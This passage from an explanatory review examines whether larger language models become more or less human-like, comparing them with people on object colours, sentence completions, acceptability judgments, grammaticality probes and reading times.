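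In every family, ρ_human rises with each increase in model size. In GPT-3, ρ_ngram also rises until the largest model, where it falls from 0.571 to 0.559. In PaLM, it falls with each increase in size. The small GPT-3 and PaLM models are closer to the counts than to people, while the largest are closer to people. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the smallest models have not yet learned the counts, somewhat larger ones fit them increasingly well, and beyond a certain size further growth brings models closer to people instead.

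The improvement is greatest on single-colour objects, where reporting bias should do the most damage. The Google Books counts are right 43.9% of the time on these objects, the largest PaLM 80.8% and the largest GPT-3 82.3%. PaLM's ρ_ngram also falls further on them, from 0.607 to 0.570. The 80.8% figure probably understates PaLM's accuracy. Liu and colleagues looked at ten of the model's errors, chosen at random, and thought only one was a clear mistake, a red picnic basket. The others included yellow mangoes, which people had rated as mostly orange, and white sinks, which people had rated as mostly grey.

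GPT-3 is unlikely to have memorised the answers, since CoDa came out in October 2021 and the training data for the largest model ended that June. The model also does not seem simply to link each object with a colour. With no examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 gave the typical colour for 55.5% of objects when the prompt used "most", but for only 27.3% when Liu and colleagues changed the word to "some", 22.5% with "few" and 14.0% with "no". A fixed link between "banana" and "yellow" would have produced the same answer with each word. Some of the drop may come from the odder wording, because "all" also lowered the score, to 49.9%.

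### Results without examples

When the prompt contains no examples, however, ρ_ngram rises with each increase in size in both GPT-3 and PaLM, and it stays above ρ_human even in the largest models. For PaLM with 540 billion parameters, ρ_ngram is 0.663 and ρ_human is 0.460. With one example, the two correlations are within about 0.01 of each other in the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models, and with five, ρ_human is higher. So the crossover depends on the prompt as well as on size.

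Five example answers can't teach a model the colours of the other 516 objects, so it must have learned those in training. The examples probably show the model that the question is about an object's usual colour. Larger models gained much more from the examples, which raised accuracy from 17.9% to 20.5% for the smallest GPT-3 and from 42.6% to 64.9% for the largest PaLM. PaLM's Memo Trap score also rose when the prompt included a worked example.

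Without examples in the prompt, accuracy still rose with model size, from 17.9% to 55.5% across the GPT-3 models and from 29.6% to 42.6% across the PaLM models. But the T5 model with 3 billion parameters scored 44.3%, more than the largest PaLM model, which is 180 times its size. This may be because T5 was trained to fill gaps in passages, which is similar to filling in a missing colour in a prompt.

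### Agreement with people beyond the counts

Part of any model's ρ_human could come from following the Google Books counts, since these have a correlation of 0.442 with people's judgments. A partial correlation removes that part. It measures how far the model and people still agree once the counts have explained what they can of each:

partial correlation = (ρ_human − 0.442 × ρ_ngram) / √((1 − ρ_ngram²) × (1 − 0.442²))

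For the largest PaLM with five examples, the numerator is 0.662 − 0.442 × 0.601, or 0.396, and the denominator is 0.717, which gives a partial correlation of 0.55. A model that copied the counts with random errors would score about 0, however many errors it made. The results are approximate because the published correlations are averages over all the objects. An exact calculation would compute the partial correlation for each object and then average them.

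| | ρ_human, no examples | ρ_ngram, no examples | Partial, no examples | Partial, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million | 0.203 | 0.488 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 0.278 | 0.580 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 0.410 | 0.635 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 0.528 | 0.650 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 0.347 | 0.615 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 0.335 | 0.644 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
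| PaLM, 540 billion | 0.460 | 0.663 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Liu and colleagues report some results inconsistently. For GPT-3 without examples, their main results give human correlations from 0.157 to 0.431, lower than those in the table above. Their appendix lists the same numbers as Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that tends to be lower than Spearman's. The table uses the appendix's Spearman values. The appendix also gives 0.440 instead of 0.460 for the largest PaLM, which would lower its partial correlation from 0.25 to 0.22.

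Without examples, the smallest GPT-3 agrees with people no more than its resemblance to the counts would predict. The largest agrees with them much more, although it also resembles the counts more closely. PaLM dips at 62 billion parameters and then rises. Larger models can therefore match the counts as well as smaller ones do, or better, and still agree with people in ways the counts don't explain, so the case for scaling doesn't depend on a fall in ρ_ngram.

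That helps the argument, because the fall with five examples is only 0.012 for GPT-3 and 0.019 for PaLM. Among the small models in *The World of an Octopus*, the correlation with the counts varied between objects with a standard deviation of roughly 0.17. If the larger models vary as much, an average over 521 objects has a standard error of about 0.007, so the GPT-3 drop could easily be chance. The random choice of examples adds more noise.

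On the other hand, a rank correlation over 11 colours hardly registers the correction that matters most. Suppose the counts put green first and yellow second for bananas, and a model swaps the two but copies the order of the other nine colours. Two colours have each moved by one place, so the squared differences sum to 2, and

ρ_ngram = 1 − (6 × 2) / (11 × 120) = 0.991

The model has gone from the wrong answer to the right one, while its measured agreement with the counts has fallen by less than 0.01. It could do the same for every object in the dataset and still appear to follow the counts almost perfectly. Accuracy is more informative here. On single-colour objects, the largest GPT-3 reached 71.2% even without examples, compared with 43.9% for the counts.

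### The choice of corpus and models

Google Books was only a stand-in for the models' training text, so the models may have been following different counts. Colour counts from Google Books and Wikipedia have a correlation of only 0.665. For example, Zhang and colleagues point out that the most common colour for a penguin in Wikipedia is blue, because "blue penguin" is the name of a species. A model that had copied its own training text perfectly might therefore score no more than about 0.67 against Google Books. The largest models reach 0.650 and 0.663 without examples, so ρ_ngram may level off partly because it is already close to that limit.

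For the same reason, a fall in ρ_ngram might mean that a model was fitting its own corpus more closely. Liu and colleagues doubt that differences between corpora could raise accuracy on single-colour objects from 44% to over 80%. Their doubt has some support from Wikipedia, whose counts pick the right colour for only 23.3% of all objects. PaLM's correlation with those counts also falls with size, from 0.449 to 0.407 with five examples. Counts from the models' own training text would be better evidence. Google had released C4, the web corpus used to train T5, but Liu and colleagues left it to later work, and the training text of GPT-3 and PaLM was not public. The counts also include only colour words that come just before the noun, so larger models may have learned the answers from longer patterns in text.

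The paper also covers few model sizes. The evidence that GPT-3 turns away from the counts comes from a single step, from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters, and those figures are outside estimates because OpenAI didn't publish the sizes. The models on either side of that step also differ in their training data, which ran to June 2021 for the largest and October 2019 for the smaller ones. The version names in the paper match models that OpenAI had already post-trained to follow instructions, so GPT-3's results may partly reflect human feedback. PaLM allows a cleaner comparison but has only three sizes.

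### Later colour tests

No known study has repeated Liu and colleagues' comparison with both people and corpus counts on newer models. Most later work on colour tests individual models or compares successive generations. Schloss Lab's *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* reports that GPT-4's ratings of how well 71 colours go with various concepts correlate strongly with people's. *Advancements and limitations of LLMs in replicating human color-word associations* (2024) compares OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, which differ in much more than size.

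Newer models can still do badly at naming an object's usual colour. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) reports a test of three vision-language models on this task, using grey pictures of objects. Molmo was right 44.5% of the time, mPLUG-Owl 25.6% and PaliGemma 4.1%. These scores reflect more than knowledge of colour, because the models also had to recognise the object and answer in the expected form.

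*ImageNetVC* (Xia, Dong and colleagues, 2023) is the closest later test of the effect of model size. Annotators looked at 50 photographs of each kind of object and wrote questions about features that most of the photographs shared, such as the colour of a Samoyed's body. The dataset has 557 colour questions with 11 possible answers, and people get 91.2% of them right. With five examples in the prompt, the accuracy of Meta's OPT models rose from 7.6% at 125 million parameters to 44.0% at 66 billion. LLaMA, a later Meta family, rose from 52.8% at 7 billion to 64.0% at 65 billion.

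The Pythia results are the most useful because all the models in that family were trained on the same text. With five examples, accuracy rose with each increase in size across the six models tested, from 23.0% at 160 million parameters to 43.3% at 12 billion. Without examples, accuracy did not improve up to 2.8 billion parameters, where it was still 18.6%, but then rose to 27.6%. This confirms that size helps, and that it helps more with examples. But training matters at least as much, since the smallest LLaMA beat an OPT model nine times its size.

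Xia, Dong and colleagues did not compare the models' answers with corpus counts, so their results can't show whether the larger models moved away from those counts. Pythia's training text is public, so the comparison would be possible for that model. Some of the errors they list seem to come from familiar word pairs. A goldfinch's tail and the tip of a flamingo's beak are both black, but ChatGPT answered yellow and pink, the colours people usually mention with each bird. Xia, Dong and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT picked up these pairings from its training text.

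## Sentence completions and acceptability judgments: closer to people, but not close

Most unfinished sentences have many reasonable endings, so a test of sentence completions compares the spread of human answers with the model's probabilities. Larger models match the human spread better and follow the counts of short word sequences less, but even the best model in the main study is far from matching people. Ratings of how acceptable a sentence sounds show a similar trend, although researchers disagree about how to get such a rating from a model.

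### Predicting what people write

Jacobs and Grobol used 3,085 sentence openings that psycholinguists had written for experiments, nearly all of them seven to ten words long. At least 100 people had typed a next word for each opening. Jacobs and Grobol gave the same openings to Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters and recorded the probability each model assigned to every word people had typed. If a model split a word into several tokens, they used only the first token's probability. Because the openings were written for experiments, they are unlikely to be in Pythia's training text, so a model probably couldn't do well through memorization.

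The rank correlation with people's answers generally rose with model size, to about 0.48 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile without its near-duplicates. The correlation with 5-gram scores from Wikipedia fell from 0.57 at 70 million parameters to 0.44 at 2.8 billion. People's answers correlate with those scores at only 0.18, so the models could follow the scores less closely without becoming much less like people. The largest model's partial correlation with people's answers, calculated as for the colour data, is about 0.46, so the 5-gram scores explain very little of its agreement with people.

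But the gain from size is small. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on the same human answers and got a correlation of 0.452 from Pythia with 160 million parameters. The correlation for a model 17 times as large is only about 0.03 higher. *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang, 2024), an earlier version of the cloze study, found rapidly diminishing returns above 410 million parameters. Even when people largely agree on an answer, a small model often ranks another word higher. Pythia with 160 million parameters ranked people's most common answer first only 28% of the time.

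Models resemble each other much more than they resemble people. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between the probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia, which different developers trained on different text. Models match people less closely than they match each other partly because there are few human answers for each sentence opening. Jacobs and Grobol don't report how well half of the participants would predict the other half, so the highest correlation a model could reach with the human answers is unknown.

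The models also give people's answers too little probability. Even the best model gave a probability of only about 0.25 to words that three in four people wrote. One reason may be that most participants finished the sentence with a single word, while a model also has to allow for longer endings. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the 160-million-parameter model's third choice is "new", which would need another word after it. To check this, Jacobs and Grobol rescaled the model's probabilities to add up to 1 over the words people had given. The most popular answers then got, if anything, slightly too much probability, while most of the others still got too little. The shortfall for popular answers therefore seems to come mainly from the probability the model gave to words nobody wrote.

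A perfect model of the corpus would still differ from people, because people don't complete sentences in proportion to corpus frequencies. *Cloze but no cigar* (Smith and Levy, 2011) compared human completions with 5-gram estimates and, according to Jacobs and Grobol's summary, found that people favoured words that are common in general and words close in meaning to what came before. In Jacobs and Grobol's own data, the number of people who gave a word has almost no correlation (0.007) with how common the word is. The findings are compatible because Jacobs and Grobol's comparison leaves out the rare words that nobody gave.

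### Repeated text, longer training and meaning

Removing near-duplicate passages from the training text had a similar effect to increasing the size of the model. It brought the models' probabilities closer to people's answers, even for the largest model, and reduced their correlation with the 5-gram scores. That correlation fell most in the small models. A likely explanation is that a repeated passage makes its word sequences look more common than they are, and small models rely more on such sequences.

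Longer training improved the fit to people only up to a point. In Jacobs and Grobol's comparison of checkpoints from the 70-million and 2.8-billion-parameter models, the fit improved early, levelled off and then declined at the longest training times. In the earlier study, the 160-million-parameter model stopped improving after about 50,000 of its 143,000 training steps. So model size and the amount of training text don't have the same effect on the fit.

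A model might also give words that differ from people's but have similar meanings. To test this, Jacobs and Grobol turned each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the word's meaning in the sentences where it was given. They listed each word's 20 nearest neighbours, once among the human answers and once among a model's answers. For "bee", the five nearest human answers are "moth", "mosquito", "spider", "bug" and "bird". The five nearest answers from the largest model are the same, except that "insect" replaces "bird".

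They divided the number of neighbours the two lists share by the number of distinct words across both lists. This averaged 48.7% for the 70-million-parameter model and 49.8% for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. With shorter lists, larger models did not do significantly better. The test may not be very sensitive, because the same model produced all the vectors, and that alone probably gives a word similar neighbours in both lists. A second analysis, based on which words appear as answers to the same opening, did show a general improvement with size. But the evidence that larger models are closer to people in meaning is much weaker than the evidence about the words themselves.

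### Scoring whole sentences

Linguists often ask people how natural a whole sentence sounds, usually on a scale from 1 to 7. These acceptability judgments are the main evidence for theories of grammar. They reflect more than grammaticality, which is whether a sentence follows the rules of the language, because people may also mark a sentence down for being confusing or implausible. *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?* (Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues, 2024) uses ratings of 1,450 sentences from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. "It is silly for one to sing in the shower" scores 1.19, and "It seems a cat to be in the tree" scores −1.11.

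A model's probability for a sentence is not directly comparable with such a rating. Every extra word lowers the probability, and so does a rare word, but people don't usually object to a sentence because it is long or mentions a chemical. The standard correction is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR:

SLOR = (p − u) / ℓ

Here p is the log probability the model gives the sentence, u is the sum of the log frequencies of its tokens taken one at a time, and ℓ is the number of tokens. SLOR makes the same correction for every model. Tjuatja and colleagues proposed a version called MORCELA, which has two adjustable numbers:

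MORCELA = (p − βu + γ) / ℓ

They fitted β and γ to the human ratings separately for each model. If β is 1 and γ is 0, MORCELA is the same as SLOR.

In an invented example, people rate two ten-token sentences equally, but the first has common words (u = −70) and the second has rarer ones (u = −80). If a model gives them log probabilities of −40 and −46, SLOR gives 3.0 and 3.4, so the sentence with rarer words wrongly scores higher. With β = 0.6 and γ = 0, MORCELA gives 0.2 for both. A model that penalises rare words more heavily needs a higher β. For example, a weaker model might give the first sentence the same log probability but the second −49, and β would then have to be 0.9 for the two scores to match.

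Tjuatja and colleagues tested Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and OPT models with up to 30 billion. Larger models generally agreed better with people's ratings, though the rise was less marked in OPT. For the two largest Pythia models, MORCELA raised the correlation with the ratings by as much as 0.17 over SLOR and 0.33 over raw log probabilities. The published figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.66 for MORCELA, compared with 0.49 for SLOR. The average ratings of two randomly split groups of human raters correlated at 0.86, so even with MORCELA the models agree with people much less than people agree with one another.

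Tjuatja and colleagues fitted the formula on four fifths of the sentences and tested it on the rest, so the gain over SLOR is not just due to having more adjustable parameters. Most of the gain came from γ, the length correction. The best value of γ was above zero for every model, so simply dividing by length favours long sentences too much.

The fitted values of β were all below 1 and tended to fall as models grew. To find out why, Tjuatja and colleagues measured how well the Pythia models predicted rare and common tokens in about 100 million tokens of text held back from training. The name of a chemical is rare in English but quite likely in the middle of a chemistry article. Larger models were better at using context to predict such words, so they penalised rare words less and needed less correction. In this respect larger models depend less on unigram frequencies and are more like people,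 but the same ability makes them worse at predicting how long people take to read rare words.

### Asking a model or comparing its probabilities

Unlike these studies, one by Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked models directly to judge sentences, using the question "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" It compared two versions of GPT-3 and ChatGPT-3.5 with 80 people. The models answered "yes" for most sentences, grammatical or not, and often changed their answer when the question was repeated.

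In *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024) tested whether size would remove the difference. They gave 40 sentences, ten times each, to Google's Bard (137 billion parameters), ChatGPT-3.5 (175 billion) and ChatGPT-4 (which they put at 1.5 trillion). Half the sentences contained an error that is easy to miss. For example, "Last month more couples had their second child than Sandra's sister did" sounds fine at first, but it compares a number of couples with one person.

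Bard and ChatGPT-3.5 did about equally well, and ChatGPT-4 did much better, answering correctly 80.3% of the time, compared with 76.1% for people. It scored 93.5% on the correct sentences, which implies about 67% on the incorrect ones, where people did better. ChatGPT-4 also changed its answer from one repetition to the next slightly more often than people did (12.5% of cases, compared with 9.6%). Dentella and colleagues conclude that model size matters but that scaling alone is unlikely to make models judge sentences as people do.

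The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the three chatbots also differ in training text and post-training, and OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size. Some of the remaining differences also matter less than they seem to, because chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, and their answers can vary even when the underlying probabilities stay the same. When Dentella and colleagues counted only the more frequent answer to each sentence, they found no significant difference in accuracy between ChatGPT-4 and people.

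Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, raised a more basic objection to the 2023 study. To answer its question, a model needs to know what "grammatically correct" means as well as whether the sentence is correct. They instead paired each sentence with a near-identical one that differed only in one grammatical feature, and checked which one the model gave the higher probability. The two GPT-3 versions chose the correct sentence nearly every time, except with clauses nested inside other clauses, where people were also below chance. The difference in surprisal between the paired sentences also predicted how many people accepted a sentence, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67.

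They also questioned the answer key, which marks "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as wrong even though 43% of participants accepted sentences of that type. They repeated the prompting experiment with the exact instructions people had received, which asked for one of two letters. The two GPT-3 versions remained near chance, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 beat the human average.

Other work supports the criticism of prompting. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found that prompted judgments were generally worse than direct probability measurements. They conclude that a failure under prompting doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review of the field, also calls prompted judgments unreliable. Hu and Frank (2024) argued that a demanding task hides abilities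 that smaller models have. If so, larger models do better under prompting partly because they are better at answering questions.

### The argument over single sentences

Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, replied that Hu, Mahowald and colleagues had used a double standard. People judged one sentence at a time, while the models only had to give the correct sentence in each pair a higher probability than the incorrect one. They argue that if probability reflects grammaticality, a cut-off should separate correct sentences from incorrect ones. They found that the best possible cut-off for the published data classified only 60% and 58% of sentences correctly for the two GPT-3 versions. For 13 other models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the figures ranged from 55% to 61%.

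They also objected to the scoring of the repeated prompting experiment. One model had replied "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", and Hu, Mahowald and colleagues had counted the final letter as a correct answer. When Leivada and colleagues marked such replies as wrong, people were more accurate than both GPT-3 versions. That doesn't affect the main claim, which was about GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. A more serious problem is that the test sentences were online when those two models were tested, so the models may have been trained on them. The same problem applies to ChatGPT-4's score in Dentella and colleagues' own study.

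Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, accept that no good cut-off exists and explain why. In their account, the probability of a sentence depends on how likely anyone is to express its message and on whether the speaker makes an error in doing so. As an approximation,

log P(correct sentence) = log P(message)

log P(incorrect sentence) = log P(message) − cost of the error

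When two sentences have the same message, subtracting one's log probability from the other's isolates the effect of a grammatical error. Otherwise, the difference in message can have a much larger effect than the error. For example, GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

They tested this account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. In English, GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave the correct sentence the higher probability in about 80% of pairs. Within pairs, differences in log probability also correlated with differences in people's ratings. But when the researchers mixed all the sentences together, a randomly chosen correct sentence outscored a randomly chosen incorrect one at most 75% of the time, even after corrections such as SLOR, compared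 with 50% for guessing.

The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts. Comparing pairs is the better test of whether a model has learned a rule, because it removes the influence of the message. But Leivada and colleagues are right that people can judge a sentence on its own, and a raw probability is not such a judgment. MORCELA is closer to the human task because it scores sentences singly, and its correlation with human judgments, about 0.66, is well above chance but well short of perfect. However, Tjuatja and colleagues chose sentences from equally plausible pairs, which removed some of the variation in message that makes single sentences hard to compare.

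### Grammar apart from probability

Leivada and colleagues raise another possibility, that models give well-formed sentences a higher probability simply because such sentences are more common in their training text. In that case, agreement with people would be a by-product of matching that text. Two newer studies tested whether models internally represent grammaticality separately from probability.

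As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on these numbers, using 50,000 sentences from books and newspapers, along with copies that had words inserted, deleted or shuffled. In six base models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters, the probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the models' probabilities did. It was worse than probability at separating plausible from implausible sentences, so it was not just detecting what people are likely to say.

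Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 base models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They averaged a model's internal activations over grammatical sentences and over ungrammatical ones, then classified new sentences by which average they were closer to. They took the example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, and tested the probe on BLiMP, which has 67 sets of sentence pairs, with each set covering one kind of error. The probe worked on 13% of the sets for the smallest Pythia model and 94% for the largest Qwen3 model, and parameter count was the best predictor of success.

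Li and Kim also built probes from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, to separate grammar from probability. Average accuracy fell by no more than 3.2 percentage points in any model, whereas a probe that detected only probability would have given the wrong answers. When the task was to choose the better sentence of a pair, the probe was up to 13.4 points less accurate than probability in small models, but up to 6.9 points more accurate in larger ones.

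These results count against the idea that larger models only register how common a sentence is. They don't show that the models judge sentences as people do, because Li and Kim scored the probes against BLiMP's correct answers rather than people's graded ratings. The probes also responded to some differences in plausibility and other qualities that affect how acceptable a sentence sounds.

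## Reading times: the case that larger models become less human-like

Reading times provide the best evidence that scaling can make models less human-like. They measure how people respond to each word as they read, whereas people judge a sentence's acceptability after reading all of it. Weak models predict reading times better as they improve. Past a certain point the trend reverses, and larger models trained on more text predict reading times worse, mainly because they predict rare words that people don't expect.

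### How researchers measure the fit

In self-paced reading, the participant presses a key to reveal each word, and a computer records the time between presses. In eye tracking, a camera records how long the eyes rest on each word. People spend less time on predictable words. For example, if someone landed in Frankfurt and took a train, "train" is more predictable than "camel" would be (Oh, 2024, *The Bigger-is-Worse Effects of Model Size and Training Data*, lecture slides). Surprisal theory, which dates from 2001, holds that the effort a word requires rises in proportion to its surprisal. If that is right, a model with human-like expectations should give high surprisal to the words on which people slow down.

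People also slow down on long words and rare words, and a difficult word can slow them on the next one too, an effect called spillover. To allow for these influences, researchers fit two regressions to the same reading times. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, a study of Chinese readers, use a typical pair:

baseline: time = a + b₁ × length + b₂ × log frequency + the same two terms for the previous word

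full: baseline + b₃ × surprisal + b₄ × surprisal of the previous word

Both regressions also allow for differences between readers. Each one gives the observed times a certain probability, and the logarithm of that probability is its log-likelihood (LL). The fit to reading times is the gain from adding surprisal:

ΔLL = LL(full) − LL(baseline)

The gain for each word is tiny. The largest gain in the Chinese study, 2,642 over 348,105 observations, makes a typical reading time less than 1% more probable. Individual reading times are so noisy that distinguishing two models requires a great many of them.

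A model's fit to reading times gets worse when its surprisals fall unevenly, so that some words' surprisals drop further than their reading times would justify. Low surprisals alone don't worsen the fit, because if every surprisal were halved, the regression would double b₃ and b₄ and make the same predictions.

### From a rising trend to a falling one

The first studies found that models with lower perplexity fit reading times better. Goodkind and Bicknell (2018), in *Predictive power of word surprisal for reading times is a linear function*, compared n-gram models with an older type of neural network and found that the fit improved steadily as perplexity fell. Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models*, tested more than two dozen models that varied in design and amount of training text, and found the same general trend. At the same perplexity,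 though, n-gram models and deep Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, generally fit better than the other designs.

A 2022 comparison of four GPT-2 models gave the opposite result, with the smallest model fitting reading times best. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) extended the comparison to 17 base models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with up to 66 billion parameters. It used two sets of reading times that most later studies also use. In Natural Stories, 181 people read ten stories at their own pace. The Dundee Corpus contains the eye movements of ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials. The fit got worse with each increase in size, in every family and on both datasets.

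Their baseline regression included word length but not word frequency or spillover, so some of the effect attributed to surprisal could have been due to frequency. Omitting them probably doesn't explain the trend, because the order of the four GPT-2 models stayed the same when the earlier study controlled for each.

Oh and Schuler then looked for the words that caused the trend. The larger models were especially good at predicting names, other nouns and adjectives. The surprisals of the smallest and largest models typically differed by more than 2 bits on these words, and the regressions for the larger models underestimated their reading times. "Presley" is easy for a model to predict after "Elvis", but people tend to take longer over names than over ordinary nouns. The regressions for larger models also overestimated reading times for some function words, such as conjunctions and words like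 "could", although models of all sizes gave these words similar surprisals.

An invented example shows how one error produces the other. Suppose people take 5 milliseconds longer to read a word for each bit of surprisal a small model assigns it. Suppose also that a larger model assigns the same surprisals as the small one, except for the name, which it predicts better.

| | Extra time people take | Surprisal, small model | Surprisal, large model | Time predicted from large model |
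|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 5 ms | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 ms |
| "but" | 25 ms | 5 bits | 5 bits | 33 ms |
| "Presley" | 60 ms | 12 bits | 8 bits | 56 ms |

The small model's surprisals fit the reading times exactly. The best straight line for the large model's surprisals has a slope of 7.7 milliseconds per bit. The steeper slope makes up for most of the missing surprisal on "Presley", but it predicts too long a reading time for "but".

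The early studies are consistent with the later results because they covered a different range of models. When Oh and Schuler tested the 2020 study's models with their own procedure, those models generally predicted reading times less well than the newer ones. Fit to reading times therefore seems to rise as models improve from a low level, peak, and then fall as they improve further.

### Separating size from training text

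The newer models were larger than the old ones and were also trained on much more text. To separate the effects of size and training data, Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, used checkpoints of eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Most of the models fit reading times best after 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. At that point, the fit had no consistent relationship with size. By the end of training, at about 300 billion tokens, the fit got worse with each increase in size.

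Neither model size nor the amount of training text is enough on its own to explain why larger models fit reading times worse. The large models fit about as well as the small ones until they had processed a lot of text. But all eight models eventually processed the same text, and the larger ones' fit declined more. Oh and Schuler attribute the decline mainly to the amount of text, and suggest that small models lack the capacity to learn the predictions that worsen the fit.

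A model can also be too small. Oh and Schuler trained eight more models, from about 6 million to 70 million parameters, for up to 10,000 steps. By the end of training, a model with about 20 million parameters fit reading times best, and both smaller and larger models did worse.

The figure of two billion tokens is approximate, since the true peak could lie anywhere between the neighbouring checkpoints at about one billion and four billion tokens. The baseline again left out word frequency, and Oh and Schuler acknowledge that including it might move the peak.

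### Rare words and leaked text

In *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) traced the effects of both size and training text to rare words. They added the Pythia family to the other three and used two more sets of eye movements: GECO, in which people read an Agatha Christie novel, and Provo, which uses 55 short passages. This time the baseline included word frequency. When they divided the words in each of the four datasets into five equal groups by frequency, the advantage of smaller models was always greatest for the rarest group.

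The Pythia checkpoints show how larger models come to predict reading times less accurately. In the first 256 training steps, models of every size mostly learn to predict common tokens. They then begin to learn rarer ones, which at first improves the fit to reading times because the surprisals of rare words start out too high. From about 2,000 steps, the larger models become better than the smaller ones at predicting rare words, and the errors in their predicted reading times grow.

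Oh, Yue and Schuler also cut the context to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens to see how larger models predict these words so well. Surprisal rose in every model, and most in the larger ones, so larger models make more use of distant words. But even with only nine tokens, larger models still predicted rare words better than smaller ones did, so they have also learned stronger associations between nearby words.

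The same ability brought the larger Pythia models closer to people's acceptability ratings, because people don't mark a sentence down much for a rare word that suits its context, even though they still read that word slowly.

A simpler explanation would be that the training text included the test passages, many of which are online, and that larger models might have memorised more of them. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, searched for passages from five reading datasets in Pythia's training text and in a public recreation of GPT-2's. Only one dataset, Provo, had passages that appeared in full in both, and most of those occurred fewer than ten times in each.

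They then trained three new models, with 28 million to 162 million parameters, on about 21 billion tokens that shared no more than 11 tokens in a row with any test passage. The larger models still fit reading times worse on all five datasets. When the researchers trained these models further on the test passages, the fit worsened more for the larger ones. The trend therefore doesn't depend on leakage, although leakage would exaggerate it.

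This weakens Oh and Schuler's original suggestion that larger models fit worse because they memorise more sequences. Oh, Zhu and Schuler think the worse fit comes from more complex associations between words. But their filter would not remove a short stock phrase or a name such as "Elvis Presley", so memorised phrases could still contribute. The search also looked only for exact matches, so it would have missed a lightly edited passage.

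### A turning point in training

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, link the peak in fit at two billion tokens to a sudden change inside the network, and argue that the number itself is a coincidence. A Transformer contains many attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens it uses when predicting the next one. Early in training, some heads quickly become specialised. Induction heads learn to continue repeated sequences. If "Presley" followed "Elvis" earlier in a text, they make "Presley" more likely after the next "Elvis". Other heads learn to link words that depend on each other grammatically, such as a verb and its subject.

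Aoyama and Wilcox trained small GPT-2-style models that processed different amounts of text between updates, which changed when the specialised heads appeared. In some models, the heads appeared after around 64 million tokens, compared with about two billion in Pythia. The peak in fit to reading times shifted with the heads' appearance in three of the four datasets. The exception was MECO, an eye-tracking dataset in which other researchers have found errors.

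The timing doesn't prove that the heads cause the decline. If they do, switching them off should improve the fit. Aoyama and Wilcox tested this by switching off heads one at a time in five models. Disabling induction heads tended to improve the fit in the Pythia models but worsen it in the GPT-2-style ones, and no correlation remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Preventing the specialisation during training worked better. A penalty on attention between grammatically related words generally gave two-layer models a better fit to reading times at the end of training. On Natural Stories, the model with the stronger penalty kept improving after the ordinary model began to decline. A penalty on copying had mixed effects, and some decline remained in many of the models. The first penalty also made the models worse at choosing the grammatical sentence in BLiMP's pairs.

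### Models as superhuman predictors

To explain these findings, Oh and Linzen argue that current models fit reading times poorly because they predict the next word much better than people can. They attribute the models' advantage to more training text, a stronger long-term memory for that text, and a stronger short-term memory for earlier words in the passage.

Oh and Linzen illustrate long-term memory with the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo". A large model has probably processed this fact many times and retained it, while many readers never knew it or have forgotten it. A reader who doesn't know the answer will still expect a city, so any plausible city name is somewhat predictable. Oh and Linzen suspect that models put more of their probability on the correct city, because training rewards only the word that came next. They expect a similar difference with idioms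 such as "spill the beans" and with famous documents, since a model can store far more of these than a person can.

Unlike people, whose short-term memory fades, a Transformer can use every earlier word in its context. When a text repeats a passage, models give the words a probability close to 1 the second time. People can't predict the repeated words as accurately, and they don't speed up as much as they would if they remembered the passage word for word. People also struggle with "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", because they lose track of which animal ate the malt. Models' surprisals don't predict how much people slow down at the main verb, "ate".

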